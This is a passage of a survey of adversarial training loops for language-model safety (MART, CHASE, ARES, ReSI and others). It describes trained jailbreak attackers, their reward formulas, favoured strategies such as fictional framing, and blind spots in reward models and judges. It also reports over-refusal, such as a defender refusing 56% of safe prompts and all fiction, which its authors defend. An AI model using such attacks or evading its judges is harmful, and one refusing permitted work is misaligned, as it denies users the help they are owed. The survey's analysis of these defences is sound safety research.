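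The scenarios differ, so the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. But an attacker that has practised on older Claude models has learned what works on them, and will tend to make any newer model look like a great advance. The benchmark also shows that Haiku 5.5 remains weak when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time.

Some other gains between releases are large. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress isn't steady, though. Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model that Anthropic tested in July 2026, but Anthropic acknowledges that the later Mythos 5.1 did so somewhat more readily. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly worse at resisting prefills and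 harmful system prompts, two weaknesses that Anthropic had repaired in Opus 4 a year earlier.

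## Rounds in which the attacker is trained as well

Anthropic's two tests of Haiku 5.5 suggest that an automated attacker's success rate depends partly on which models it has practised on. A developer can retrain the attacker whenever the chat model changes, so that each round updates both models. The attacker learns from the prompts that worked, and the chat model, or defender, learns safe answers to the same prompts. The developer gets new attacks without paying people to write them, but success rates become harder to interpret because the attacker is changing too.

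### Four rounds of MART

An early example dates from 2023, when researchers at Meta and the University of Illinois built a loop that needed only about 2,400 human-written attack prompts. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, used roughly 1,700 of these for training and kept the rest for testing. Both models began as the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The attacker first learned to read one prompt and write another on the same topic and in the same style. Each round then had four steps:

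1. The attacker read prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The defender answered the new prompts, and two reward models scored each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker, each paired with the older prompt it came from.
4. Answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness became training examples for the defender.

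The defender learned by supervised fine-tuning on its own best answers. Ge and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so these were not rounds of RLHF, although the reward models were trained on human preferences. The helpfulness requirement kept flat refusals out of the training data. In one example in the paper, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't qualify.

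These are the violation rates by round, as judged by the safety reward model:

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out human prompts | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming prompts | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 84.7%, comes from the first row. The first round halved the violation rate on those prompts, and the fourth reduced the remaining rate by less than a fifth.

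The first two rows are fixed tests, while the third is adaptive. In the second round, the rate on held-out prompts fell by a third, but the attacker's own rate rose slightly. The attacker fell behind the defender only in the last two rounds. This might mean that the defender had become hard to attack in general, or that the attacker had run out of new attacks, since it could only write variations on prompts that had already worked. Ge and colleagues found it hard to collect enough data for another round once the attacker's rate was near 10%, and they suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop.

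They also tried attackers that didn't learn from round to round. One was a model that received a few example attacks and wrote more. Its prompts succeeded least often, and the defender trained on them improved least. Another was GCG, a search procedure that finds strings of odd characters to add to a prompt. GCG drew the most unsafe answers in the first round but lost much of its effect once the defender had trained on its strings. This is reasonable evidence that updating the attacker helps. However, the updated attacker was trained on prompts with the same topics and styles as the held-out test, so its advantage may be larger on that test than elsewhere.

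Human raters found a smaller improvement. They judged 17.2% of answers to the held-out prompts to be violations before training and 8.0% after four rounds, a fall of just over half. Overoptimization could explain the difference, because the same reward model selected the training answers and scored the results. But the reward model also flagged only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, neither of which had trained against it, so it seems to have missed violations by safer models generally. Either way, the human figure is the better estimate of how much safer the defender became.

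### CHASE: more answers, but less harmful ones

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained both models with reinforcement learning. Automated judges supplied the rewards, so this wasn't strictly RLHF either. The 14-billion-parameter attacker rewrote harmful requests. It saw no examples of known attacks and learned by trial and error which rewrites worked against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

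The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which writes several outputs for the same input and compares their rewards. Each output's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward)/(the group's standard deviation)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight rewrites earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that request.

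The attacker's reward was

(1 − r) × (s + c)/2 × I

where r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise. The other terms run from 0 to 1: s measures how specific the answer is, c how convincing it is, and I how fully it serves the original request. Because the terms multiply, the attacker can't earn much by turning a harmful request into an innocent one that the defender is happy to answer.

GRPO worked less well for the defender, which initially complied with nearly every attack the attacker had found and so had few refusals to learn from. After GRPO, it refused 48% of those attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many of the defender's answers to each attack, kept the best refusals, and trained the defender to imitate them along with helpful answers to ordinary requests. If the defender never refused an attack, another model wrote the refusal.

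They ran the whole cycle three times and tested each defender against five published attack methods that they had kept out of training. The harmfulness score is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a fully specific and convincing harmful answer. The second row below is calculated from the refusal rates that they published for each method:

| Measure | Before | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
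|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks: harmfulness score | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Held-out attacks: share not refused | 67% | 49% | 33% | 26% |
| Trained attacker: share not refused | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Trained attacker: harmfulness score | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

With each iteration, the defender refused more of the held-out attacks but fewer of the trained attacker's. Both can happen because the attackers differ. Training taught the defender to resist several general methods, but the CHASE attacker was also retrained in each iteration and could search for attacks the defender would still answer.

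The answers the defender still gave were usually much less harmful. The attacker's harmfulness score is the share of requests not refused multiplied by the average quality of the harmful answers. This was 51% × 0.92, or 0.47, in the first iteration and 76% × 0.29, or 0.22, in the third. The success rate counts any answer that isn't a refusal, however useless. On one of the two sets of requests, the third attacker avoided a refusal 82% of the time, but the answers averaged only 1.80 for convincingness and 1.45 for specificity on scales that start at 1. Many of these successes were probably near-harmless answers to requests that the attacker had softened.

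The result was less encouraging than the average on the other set, which came from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. The attacker scored 0.311 there in the second iteration and 0.306 in the third, because a higher success rate almost exactly offset weaker answers. Each attacker had trained against the defender from the previous iteration and presumably faced the same one in this test. If so, the second defender was about as vulnerable to a newly trained attacker as the first had been. Nobody trained an attacker against the third defender, so its score of 0.115 covers only the five held-out methods.

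Some of those methods are harder to resist than others. PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal, still got an answer from the final defender more than half the time.

### Did it matter which attacks the defender saw?

To test whether any collection of attacks would have worked as well, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way on attacks from PAIR. Its harmfulness score, averaged over all five attack methods, fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on the CHASE attacker's rewrites. But that average includes PAIR itself, against which the second defender did very well. On the other four methods, which neither defender had seen in training, the published scores work out to a fall of about 9% for the PAIR-trained defender and 51% for the CHASE-trained one.

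This large difference supports the idea that an attacker left to explore can find weaknesses that many methods share. But the comparison covers only the first iteration, so it doesn't show how much repeating the cycle added.

The defender also became much less useful. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but on XSTest it refused 56% of the safe prompts. In Microsoft's earlier test, a slightly older Llama model of the same size had refused 2.4%. The CHASE defender answered two of 25 safe prompts set in contexts such as games and fiction. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

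Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fiction is a sensible trade, because so many jailbreaks use a fictional setting. That might suit a customer-service bot, but it would make a poor writing assistant. They also published data on refusals of harmless requests only for the first iteration, so some of the later improvement, from 0.272 to 0.115, could have come from refusing more of those requests.

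### Keeping the two sides evenly matched

Training the attacker doesn't seem to lead inevitably to heavy refusals. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained the attacker and the defender with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. Half of the defender's training requests were harmless, and it earned a reward for answering them well. The trained defenders answered 94% to 96% of XSTest's safe prompts, about as many as before training.

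Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if neither model had any practice, the defender soon dominated, because it is easier to turn away weak attacks than to invent good ones. An attacker that nearly always fails gives GRPO little to work with, so they trained the attacker alone first, and compared attackers of two sizes. These are attack success rates on fixed tests of the same 7-billion-parameter defender:

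| Test | Before training | Trained with 7B attacker | Trained with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender on all four tests, but each result comes from a single run. In a later experiment, repeated runs of the same recipe typically differed by about five percentage points on WildJailbreak and six on DAN, so the gap on DAN could easily be due to chance.

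DAN, a set of jailbreaks shared online, also showed the smallest proportional improvement. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is because their attacker had stopped exploring. By the end of training, it almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker is rewarded for using whatever already works, but not for trying a different approach. Two methods for making its word choices less predictable mostly changed the phrasing rather than the underlying strategy.

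### A rising success rate against a changing defender

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava tried to reproduce this narrowing with a different defender. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each, updating the attacker twice and the defender once per round. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and earned a reward of 1 for every success. Tava then trained the defender with DPO to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers it had given.

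The median success rate against the current defender rose from 4.2% over the first three attacker updates to 40.1% over the last three. The attacker had also changed, so this rise does not mean that the defender became almost ten times as harmful. Tava therefore also tested each attacker on a frozen copy of the original defender, using 26 other requests. The first attack on each request succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time before training, and between 58% and 81% at the end. The attacker's improvement is more than enough to explain the rise against the current defender.

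The defender may have improved. In the three runs, the attacker's best success rates against the current defender were 58%, 31% and 42%, while the final attackers reached 73%, 58% and 81% against the frozen defender. Effective training would lower the rate against the trained defender, but this is weak evidence because the two tests used different requests, and with 26 requests, chance alone could move a rate by about ten percentage points.

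Tava didn't run a fixed test of harmfulness on the trained defenders, so the study can't show how much safer they became, or whether they resisted anything other than this attacker. It reports that refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two in 56.

The result also depends on how much training each side received. Over a full run, the attacker could train on up to 12,288 of its own attacks, while the defender could receive at most 768 successful ones. If the defender had received more training, the success rate might have fallen over time, as it eventually did in MART.

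### How attacks become more alike

To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for the same request and used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. A larger average distance between the lists means the attacks are more varied. By the end of training, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value.

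Length probably explains some of this fall, but not most of it. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tended to look more alike on this measure even before training began. When only attacks of similar length were compared, the figures were 68% to 72%. Tava also chose to stop after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold for reduced diversity, which could make the final figures look slightly worse than they would in a study with a fixed end point.

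The mix of strategies changed more visibly. Requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of successful attacks early on and 63% near the end. At the last update, their share was 79% in one run but 32% in another, where attacks that built a harmless-looking backstory were about as common.

Variety didn't fall steadily either. In two of the runs it rose well above its starting level during the first few updates, so someone who ran only a short experiment could conclude that training makes an attacker more inventive.

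Tava had no comparison run with a frozen defender, so it is unclear whether the narrowing came from training the two models together or just from rewarding success. In either case, the defender can learn only from the narrower set of attacks it meets. The CHASE attacker also settled on fictional framings, and its defender learned to refuse fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies, which might help, but neither Microsoft study tested this.

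### The cost of attack and defence

If both sides can keep improving, the long-run result depends on how much each gains from additional effort. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organization FAR.AI presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, measured this. The researchers trained models mostly to sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. An attack succeeded if adding a few tokens to the text made the model mislabel it. This makes success easy to judge, but these models don't write answers that could be harmful.

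Howe and colleagues mainly used GCG as the attacker, which doesn't learn between rounds. In each round, they ran GCG again on the current model, added 200 newly attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. They also ran GCG for longer in later rounds, because otherwise it would hardly ever have succeeded. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% after more rounds.

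Those figures assume that the attacker's budget in the test stays the same. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues also worked out how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and plotted this against the computation spent on the defender's training. On a chart where each step along an axis multiplies the amount, the results for each model lay roughly along a line, which corresponds to

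attack cost = k × (defence cost)^m

where m is the slope of the line and k is a constant. If m were 1, doubling the defender's training would double the cost of an attack. For every model size they studied, m was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a hundred times as much training would make an attack only ten times as expensive. An attacker who matched the defender's increase in spending would therefore succeed more often than before.

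This comparison concerns how fast each side's resource needs grow, not their totals. A defender spends resources on training once, whereas an attacker spends them on each text. Defence could therefore remain practical for a long time even if the growth rates favour the attacker.

Howe and colleagues measured the slope and didn't derive it from theory, so the reason for the attacker's advantage is uncertain. GCG may be part of the reason, because to create training examples the defender has to run the same compute-intensive search as an attacker, for hundreds of texts in each round. Howe and colleagues note that searching within a model's internal representations takes less compute and might shift the slope in the defender's favour. The slope was even worse for the defender on attacks that the model hadn't trained against.

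Using larger models could reverse the attacker's advantage. Each model size has its own line, and the lines for larger models sit at higher levels of attack compute. Suppose that training a small model with 16 times as much compute means an attacker needs 4 times as much, but using the same training compute on a larger model means the attacker needs 32 times as much. The compute needed for an attack then grows faster than the compute used for training, even though the slope for each model is still below 1. If the lines for ever larger models kept shifting this way, defence would eventually have the advantage.

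There are some reasons to expect this. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become as robust as smaller ones, though each round took more compute. Every step of GCG also requires running the model, so attacking a larger model takes more compute. When the attacker inserted its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of the protection they had learned, while some smaller ones stopped improving.

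There is still little evidence. Larger models kept any initial advantage in robustness, but adversarial training didn't increase it. No model, large or small, was reliably protected when the attacker put its tokens at the beginning of the text. The compute counted for defence also excludes pretraining, which is by far the largest part of the extra compute a bigger model needs.

Such trends can also change as experiments get larger. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), a preview of the study, reported that training against random tokens protected only larger models against GCG. The full study, which included models about ten times as large, found that smaller models benefited more.

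It is also uncertain how far the slopes apply to attackers like those in CHASE or Tava's experiment. GCG has to repeat its search for every text, whereas a trained attacker uses most of its compute during training and can then write new attacks with little more. This could make the balance less favourable to the defender than Howe and colleagues found.

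## Automated repair in 2026: ARES and ReSI

MART and CHASE automated the attacks, but people still chose the training method, and the models that scored the answers stayed the same from round to round. Two systems from 2026 automate more of the work. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repairs the reward model as well as the policy. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search to choose the attacks, training method and data for each round, and accepts a new version only if it passes a test of safety and usefulness.

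### How a blind spot can survive every round

A reward model has a blind spot if it fails to score some kind of harmful answer below a safe one. Suppose that someone poses as an expert witness and asks for help faking a video for a courtroom demonstration. The policy writes eight answers, four harmful and four refusals. A sound reward model might give the harmful answers 1 and the refusals 2. A reward model with a blind spot gives the harmful answers 3, perhaps because they read like competent professional help. The weakness can then persist as follows:

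1. The harmful answers score above the average of 2.5, so reinforcement learning makes them more likely.
2. The developer collects comparisons on the new policy and retrains the reward model. This corrects the mistake only if someone tries a similar request and recognizes the answer as harmful.
3. If nobody does, the new reward model will probably make the same mistake, and the next policy will learn from it. Restarting the policy from the original model doesn't help, because it trains against the same wrong scores.
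4. If the reward model also decides which attacks succeeded, as in MART, the loop records this attack as a failure and never adds it to the training data.

More rounds therefore help only if they add judgements that don't share the blind spot. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a large reward model standing in for people provided such judgements in every round. They also tried keeping the reward models from all rounds and training on the lowest score among them. That can protect against a mistake that only some of the models make, but not one they all share.

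### Repairing the reward model before the policy

Liang and colleagues tested ARES on a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model modified so that it doesn't refuse, builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer to the request. An automated judge then rates the policy's answer for harm from 0 to 5, while the reward model scores the attacker's two answers. These ratings and scores show whether the policy, the reward model or both failed.

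The search favours joint failures. After a successful attack, ARES raises the chance of reusing each of its components:

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 × J/5 + 0.2 × min(R/40, 1))

J is the judge's rating and R is the reward model's score for the harmful answer. If J is 5, the weight rises by 20% when R is 0 and by 40% when R is 40. A cap and a rescaling step then stop any one component from dominating.

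ARES first trains the reward model on the cases it got wrong. It then uses the repaired reward model to train the policy on the requests the policy failed on. Both steps also include general helpfulness data and examples meant to prevent false refusals. After the repair, the reward model preferred the right answer in 94.8% of a set of difficult safety comparisons, up from 78.7%.

Liang and colleagues argue that repairing only the policy would perpetuate the joint failures. Their experiments give this some support:

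| Training | HarmBench: safe answers | StrongReject: safe answers | XSTest: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 75% | 79% | 7% |
| Policy only, 3,000 ARES attacks | 86% | 94% | 9% |
| Both models, 10,800 public safety comparisons | 88% | 94% | 9% |
| Both models, 4,000 ARES attacks | 95% | 97% | 10% |

HarmBench and StrongReject are public sets of harmful requests. Repairing both the policy and the reward model worked better than repairing only the policy. The difference in the number of attacks probably doesn't explain this, since repairing both with just 2,000 attacks already gave 91% on HarmBench. But the policy also improved a lot with the original reward model, which could still correct it wherever that reward model detected the harm. Liang and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,000 attacks exposed joint failures, so it is unknown how much of the problem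 can be solved only by repairing the reward model.

The judge counts an answer as safe only if it is a complete refusal. A vague or partial answer counts as unsafe, so these percentages partly reflect how often a model refuses outright.

### The second round of attacks

During the first search, 63.5% of attempts exposed a vulnerability. When Liang and colleagues attacked the repaired model, the rate fell to 4.3%. On HarmBench, which the search did not use, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25% to 5%.

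ARES never trains the attacker's own parameters, only the weights that decide which components it combines. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the second search learned new weights or kept the old ones, so it isn't clear how far the second attacker adapted to the repaired model. If it kept the old weights, it concentrated on combinations that had worked against the old model, the same ones the repair had targeted. Adaptation could matter a lot. In a separate test, a policy repaired with attacks from the adaptive search gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 88% when the search chose components at random.

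Even with new weights, the second search would have drawn on the same lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so its prompts, though presumably new, were of the kind used in the repair. The lists also cover only single messages, and Liang and colleagues note that ARES isn't designed to defend against attacks such as GCG. They had a second attacker, built on a different language model, and used its attacks to repair a separate copy of the policy. Testing the copy repaired with the first attacker's data against this second attacker would have been a better test.

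There was no second repair, so the 4.3% also doesn't show what one would achieve. Finding 4,000 vulnerabilities took about 6,300 attempts at the original rate, and the same number of attempts at 4.3% would yield only about 270. MART had run into the same shortage of vulnerabilities.

### Would fixing the rest cause more refusals?

Liang and colleagues write that the remaining failures often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. They argue that trying to eliminate these failures typically makes a model overly cautious and sharply increases false refusals. They didn't test this, since it would have required a second repair.

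Their closest evidence comes from leaving out the examples meant to prevent false refusals. The share of safe answers on StrongReject rose from 97% to 99%, while false refusals on XSTest rose from 10% to 19%. This shows a trade-off like the one in Llama 2's experiment, but not that a second repair would increase false refusals as much if it kept those examples.

Other results from the same paper suggest that the rate of false refusals depends on the data used for repair. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using attacks from an older method called APRT gave 92% on StrongReject with 19% false refusals, while using ARES attacks gave 94% with 9%. Better attacks therefore produced a safer model that also refused fewer harmless requests, so fixing the remaining 4.3% might cause fewer false refusals than Liang and colleagues suggest.

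### ReSI's pilot trials and acceptance gate

ReSI doesn't train a reward model. In each round, it searches for a way to make the current model safer. Zheng and colleagues, based mainly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, divide the round into three stages:

1. Three automated attack methods rewrite harmful requests from the public WildJailbreak training set. ReSI keeps the attacks that fully succeed against the current model.
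2. ReSI runs short pilot trials, each with one source of attacks and one training method. A trial normally uses 512 successful attacks. The two combinations that most reduce attack success go forward.
3. ReSI trains on all the successful attacks from the chosen source and revises the recipe if the result falls short. For example, it can add harmless requests that look like attacks if the model refuses too much.

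The training methods include supervised training on paired harmful and harmless requests, training the model to criticize unsafe answers, and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o helps choose among permitted revisions, but the search procedure doesn't change between rounds.

A candidate must then pass three tests, which together form the gate:

- Its attack success rate must be lower than the current model's.
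- Its rate of answering safe XSTest prompts must be no more than 3 percentage points below the first model's.
- Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, must be no more than 3 points below the first model's.

Of the candidates that pass, ReSI accepts the one with the largest safety gain. The comparison with the first model matters because a loss of 3 points per round against the previous version could add up to 9 points over three rounds.

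The gate's tests are too small to be very precise. Each usefulness test has only 50 prompts, so one extra refusal lowers the score by 2 points. A candidate can refuse one more safe prompt than the first model did and still pass, but not two. The safety test normally uses 128 requests, and one fewer successful attack is enough to pass. Luck could easily decide some of these results, especially when ReSI tries many candidates on the same prompts.

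### Attack success before and after ReSI

Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models but published full scores only from before the first round and after the last accepted one. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | H-CoT | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 3.75% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
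| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 53.50% → 3.00% | 98% → 18% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 33.25% → 2.00% | 100% → 0% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 0.25% → 0.25% | 82% → 6% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

WildJailbreak's test prompts are separate from its training prompts but similar to them. ReSI never trained on the other three tests. H-CoT inserts text that imitates the model's safety reasoning, and X-Teaming attacks over several turns, adapting to the model's answers.

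X-Teaming gives the best evidence that the models learned something general, because ReSI did not use it for training or for choosing candidates. Its average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The test is also demanding, with up to ten attack plans for each of 159 harmful goals. Under the same limits, X-Teaming succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 84.85% against Claude Opus 5.

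These rates count only complete compliance, a 5 on the judge's five-point scale. An answer with explicitly prohibited content that doesn't fully serve the request can score 4 and count as a successful defence. ARES counts anything short of complete refusal as unsafe, so the two papers' rates aren't comparable. ReSI selects attacks, tests candidates and scores the final models with the same GPT-4o judge, so a blind spot in that judge could persist through every round, much like one in a reward model.

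Usefulness changed as follows, with higher scores better:

| Model | Safe XSTest prompts answered | IFEval instructions followed | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GPQA Diamond (science reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.0% → 98.8% | 94.5% → 93.2% | 85.7% → 84.9% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 96.0% → 93.2% | 86.5% → 84.8% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.4% → 98.4% | 95.8% → 93.7% | 87.2% → 86.3% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
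| Safin-1 | 88.4% → 85.6% | 90.1% → 88.3% | 77.1% → 79.4% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

Qwen and DeepSeek became much harder to attack while refusing fewer safe prompts, so large safety gains don't always come with more false refusals. Ministral lost the most on knowledge and reasoning, which the gate doesn't test. The GPQA set has only 198 questions, so chance could explain much of that drop.

Zheng and colleagues also compared ReSI with MAGIC, which, like CHASE, trains an attacker and a defender together. On Qwen, the two methods had the same rate on the multi-turn X-Teaming attack, but the model trained with MAGIC answered only 92.0% of safe XSTest prompts, fewer than the one trained with ReSI. On Ministral and DeepSeek, ReSI did much better than MAGIC against X-Teaming.

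### Where the gains ran out

The published scores can't show whether the second round helped less than the first. Zheng and colleagues describe only one later round in detail, Qwen's second. In a pilot trial, the H-CoT attack succeeded 16% of the time. After full-scale training on about four times as many examples, it succeeded 26% of the time, and the IFEval score fell to 92%, 6 points below the original model's. The amount of training and the mix of data had also changed, so the extra examples may not have been the cause.

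The gate stopped this bad candidate from becoming the next version, but ReSI used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, H-CoT's success rate was 4% and the IFEval score was 96%, which was good enough to pass. After 50 steps, the H-CoT rate was 8%, but with 50 H-CoT requests, that is only two more successful attacks.

According to Zheng and colleagues, all four searches ended because no further candidate passed the gate. This needn't mean that the models had become as safe as they could be. Once attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of the WildJailbreak validation requests, the gate switches to H-CoT and requires a lower success rate there. DeepSeek finished with an H-CoT rate of 0%, which no candidate could beat. If the validation set gave the same result, the gate would have rejected every further update, even though X-Teaming still succeeded 37.74% of the time.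 (DeepSeek had also completed three rounds, the default maximum.)

A gate with a harder safety test might have allowed further progress. As with Safe RLHF, a single round with the same total training budget would be a useful control.

### A loss of usefulness in Safin-1.5

Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Safin-1.5*, describe one ReSI round on a modified version of Safin-1. They had first used a method called REX to move hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking into separate parts of the model, which they remove before release. The main comparison in *Safin-1.5* is between Safin-1 and the finished model, but the effect of ReSI is clearer from the middle column here:

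| Measure | Safin-1 | With REX, before ReSI | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak success | 2.10% | 2.10% | 1.20% |
| HarmBench success | 0.25% | 1.00% | 1.25% |
| H-CoT success | 82% | 64% | 14% |
| X-Teaming success | 64.78% | Not published | 32.08% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 88.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| IFEval prompts fully followed | 85.58% | 92.61% | 87.06% |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.1% | 79.2% | 76.8% |

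Compared with Safin-1, the finished model is much safer and about as useful. But the ReSI round itself made the model less useful on all three measures. The number of safe XSTest prompts it didn't fully answer rose from 12 to 33 out of 250. The rise on HarmBench was one successful attack out of 400, which could easily be chance.

Surprisingly, the gate accepted this update even though the fall of 8.4 points on XSTest is nearly three times ReSI's default tolerance. *Safin-1.5* doesn't state the tolerance used. The small validation set may have missed the problem. If the model before ReSI answered 48 of 50 safe prompts, a candidate would need to answer 47 to pass. A model that answers 86.8% of such prompts would pass less than one time in ten, though trying several candidates would raise the chance that one passed. Alternatively, the developers may have used the original Safin-1 as the reference,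 in which case the fall was only 1.6 points.

X-Teaming's success rate halved between Safin-1 and Safin-1.5, but the share due to ReSI is unknown because there is no figure for the middle version. H-CoT's rate had already fallen 18 points before the ReSI round began.

### Did each round face attacks the loop hadn't trained on?

For both systems, the answer depends on which test one means:

| System | Test | When | Similar attacks in training? | Used to choose the model? |
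|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Second search for vulnerabilities | After the only repair | Yes | No |
| ARES | HarmBench and StrongReject | After the only repair | No | None described |
| ReSI | Held-out WildJailbreak requests | During every round | Yes | Yes |
| ReSI | H-CoT | Rounds that start below 5% on WildJailbreak | No | Yes |
| ReSI | X-Teaming | After the last accepted round | No | No |

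ARES had only one round of repair, and its figure of 4.3% comes from attacks similar to those in training. The results on HarmBench and StrongReject are better evidence that the repair generalized, but both are fixed tests.

ReSI comes closer to testing new attacks during the loop, because its gate can use H-CoT. But choosing candidates by their H-CoT scores makes those scores better than they would be on fresh requests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the H-CoT prompts used for selection overlap with those in the final test and aren't independent evidence. Both sets contain 50 prompts, so they may be identical.

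Running X-Teaming on every accepted version, without using the results to choose among candidates, would have avoided this problem. For DeepSeek, it would have given four measurements, including one of the starting model, and shown whether the third round still improved resistance to an unfamiliar attack.
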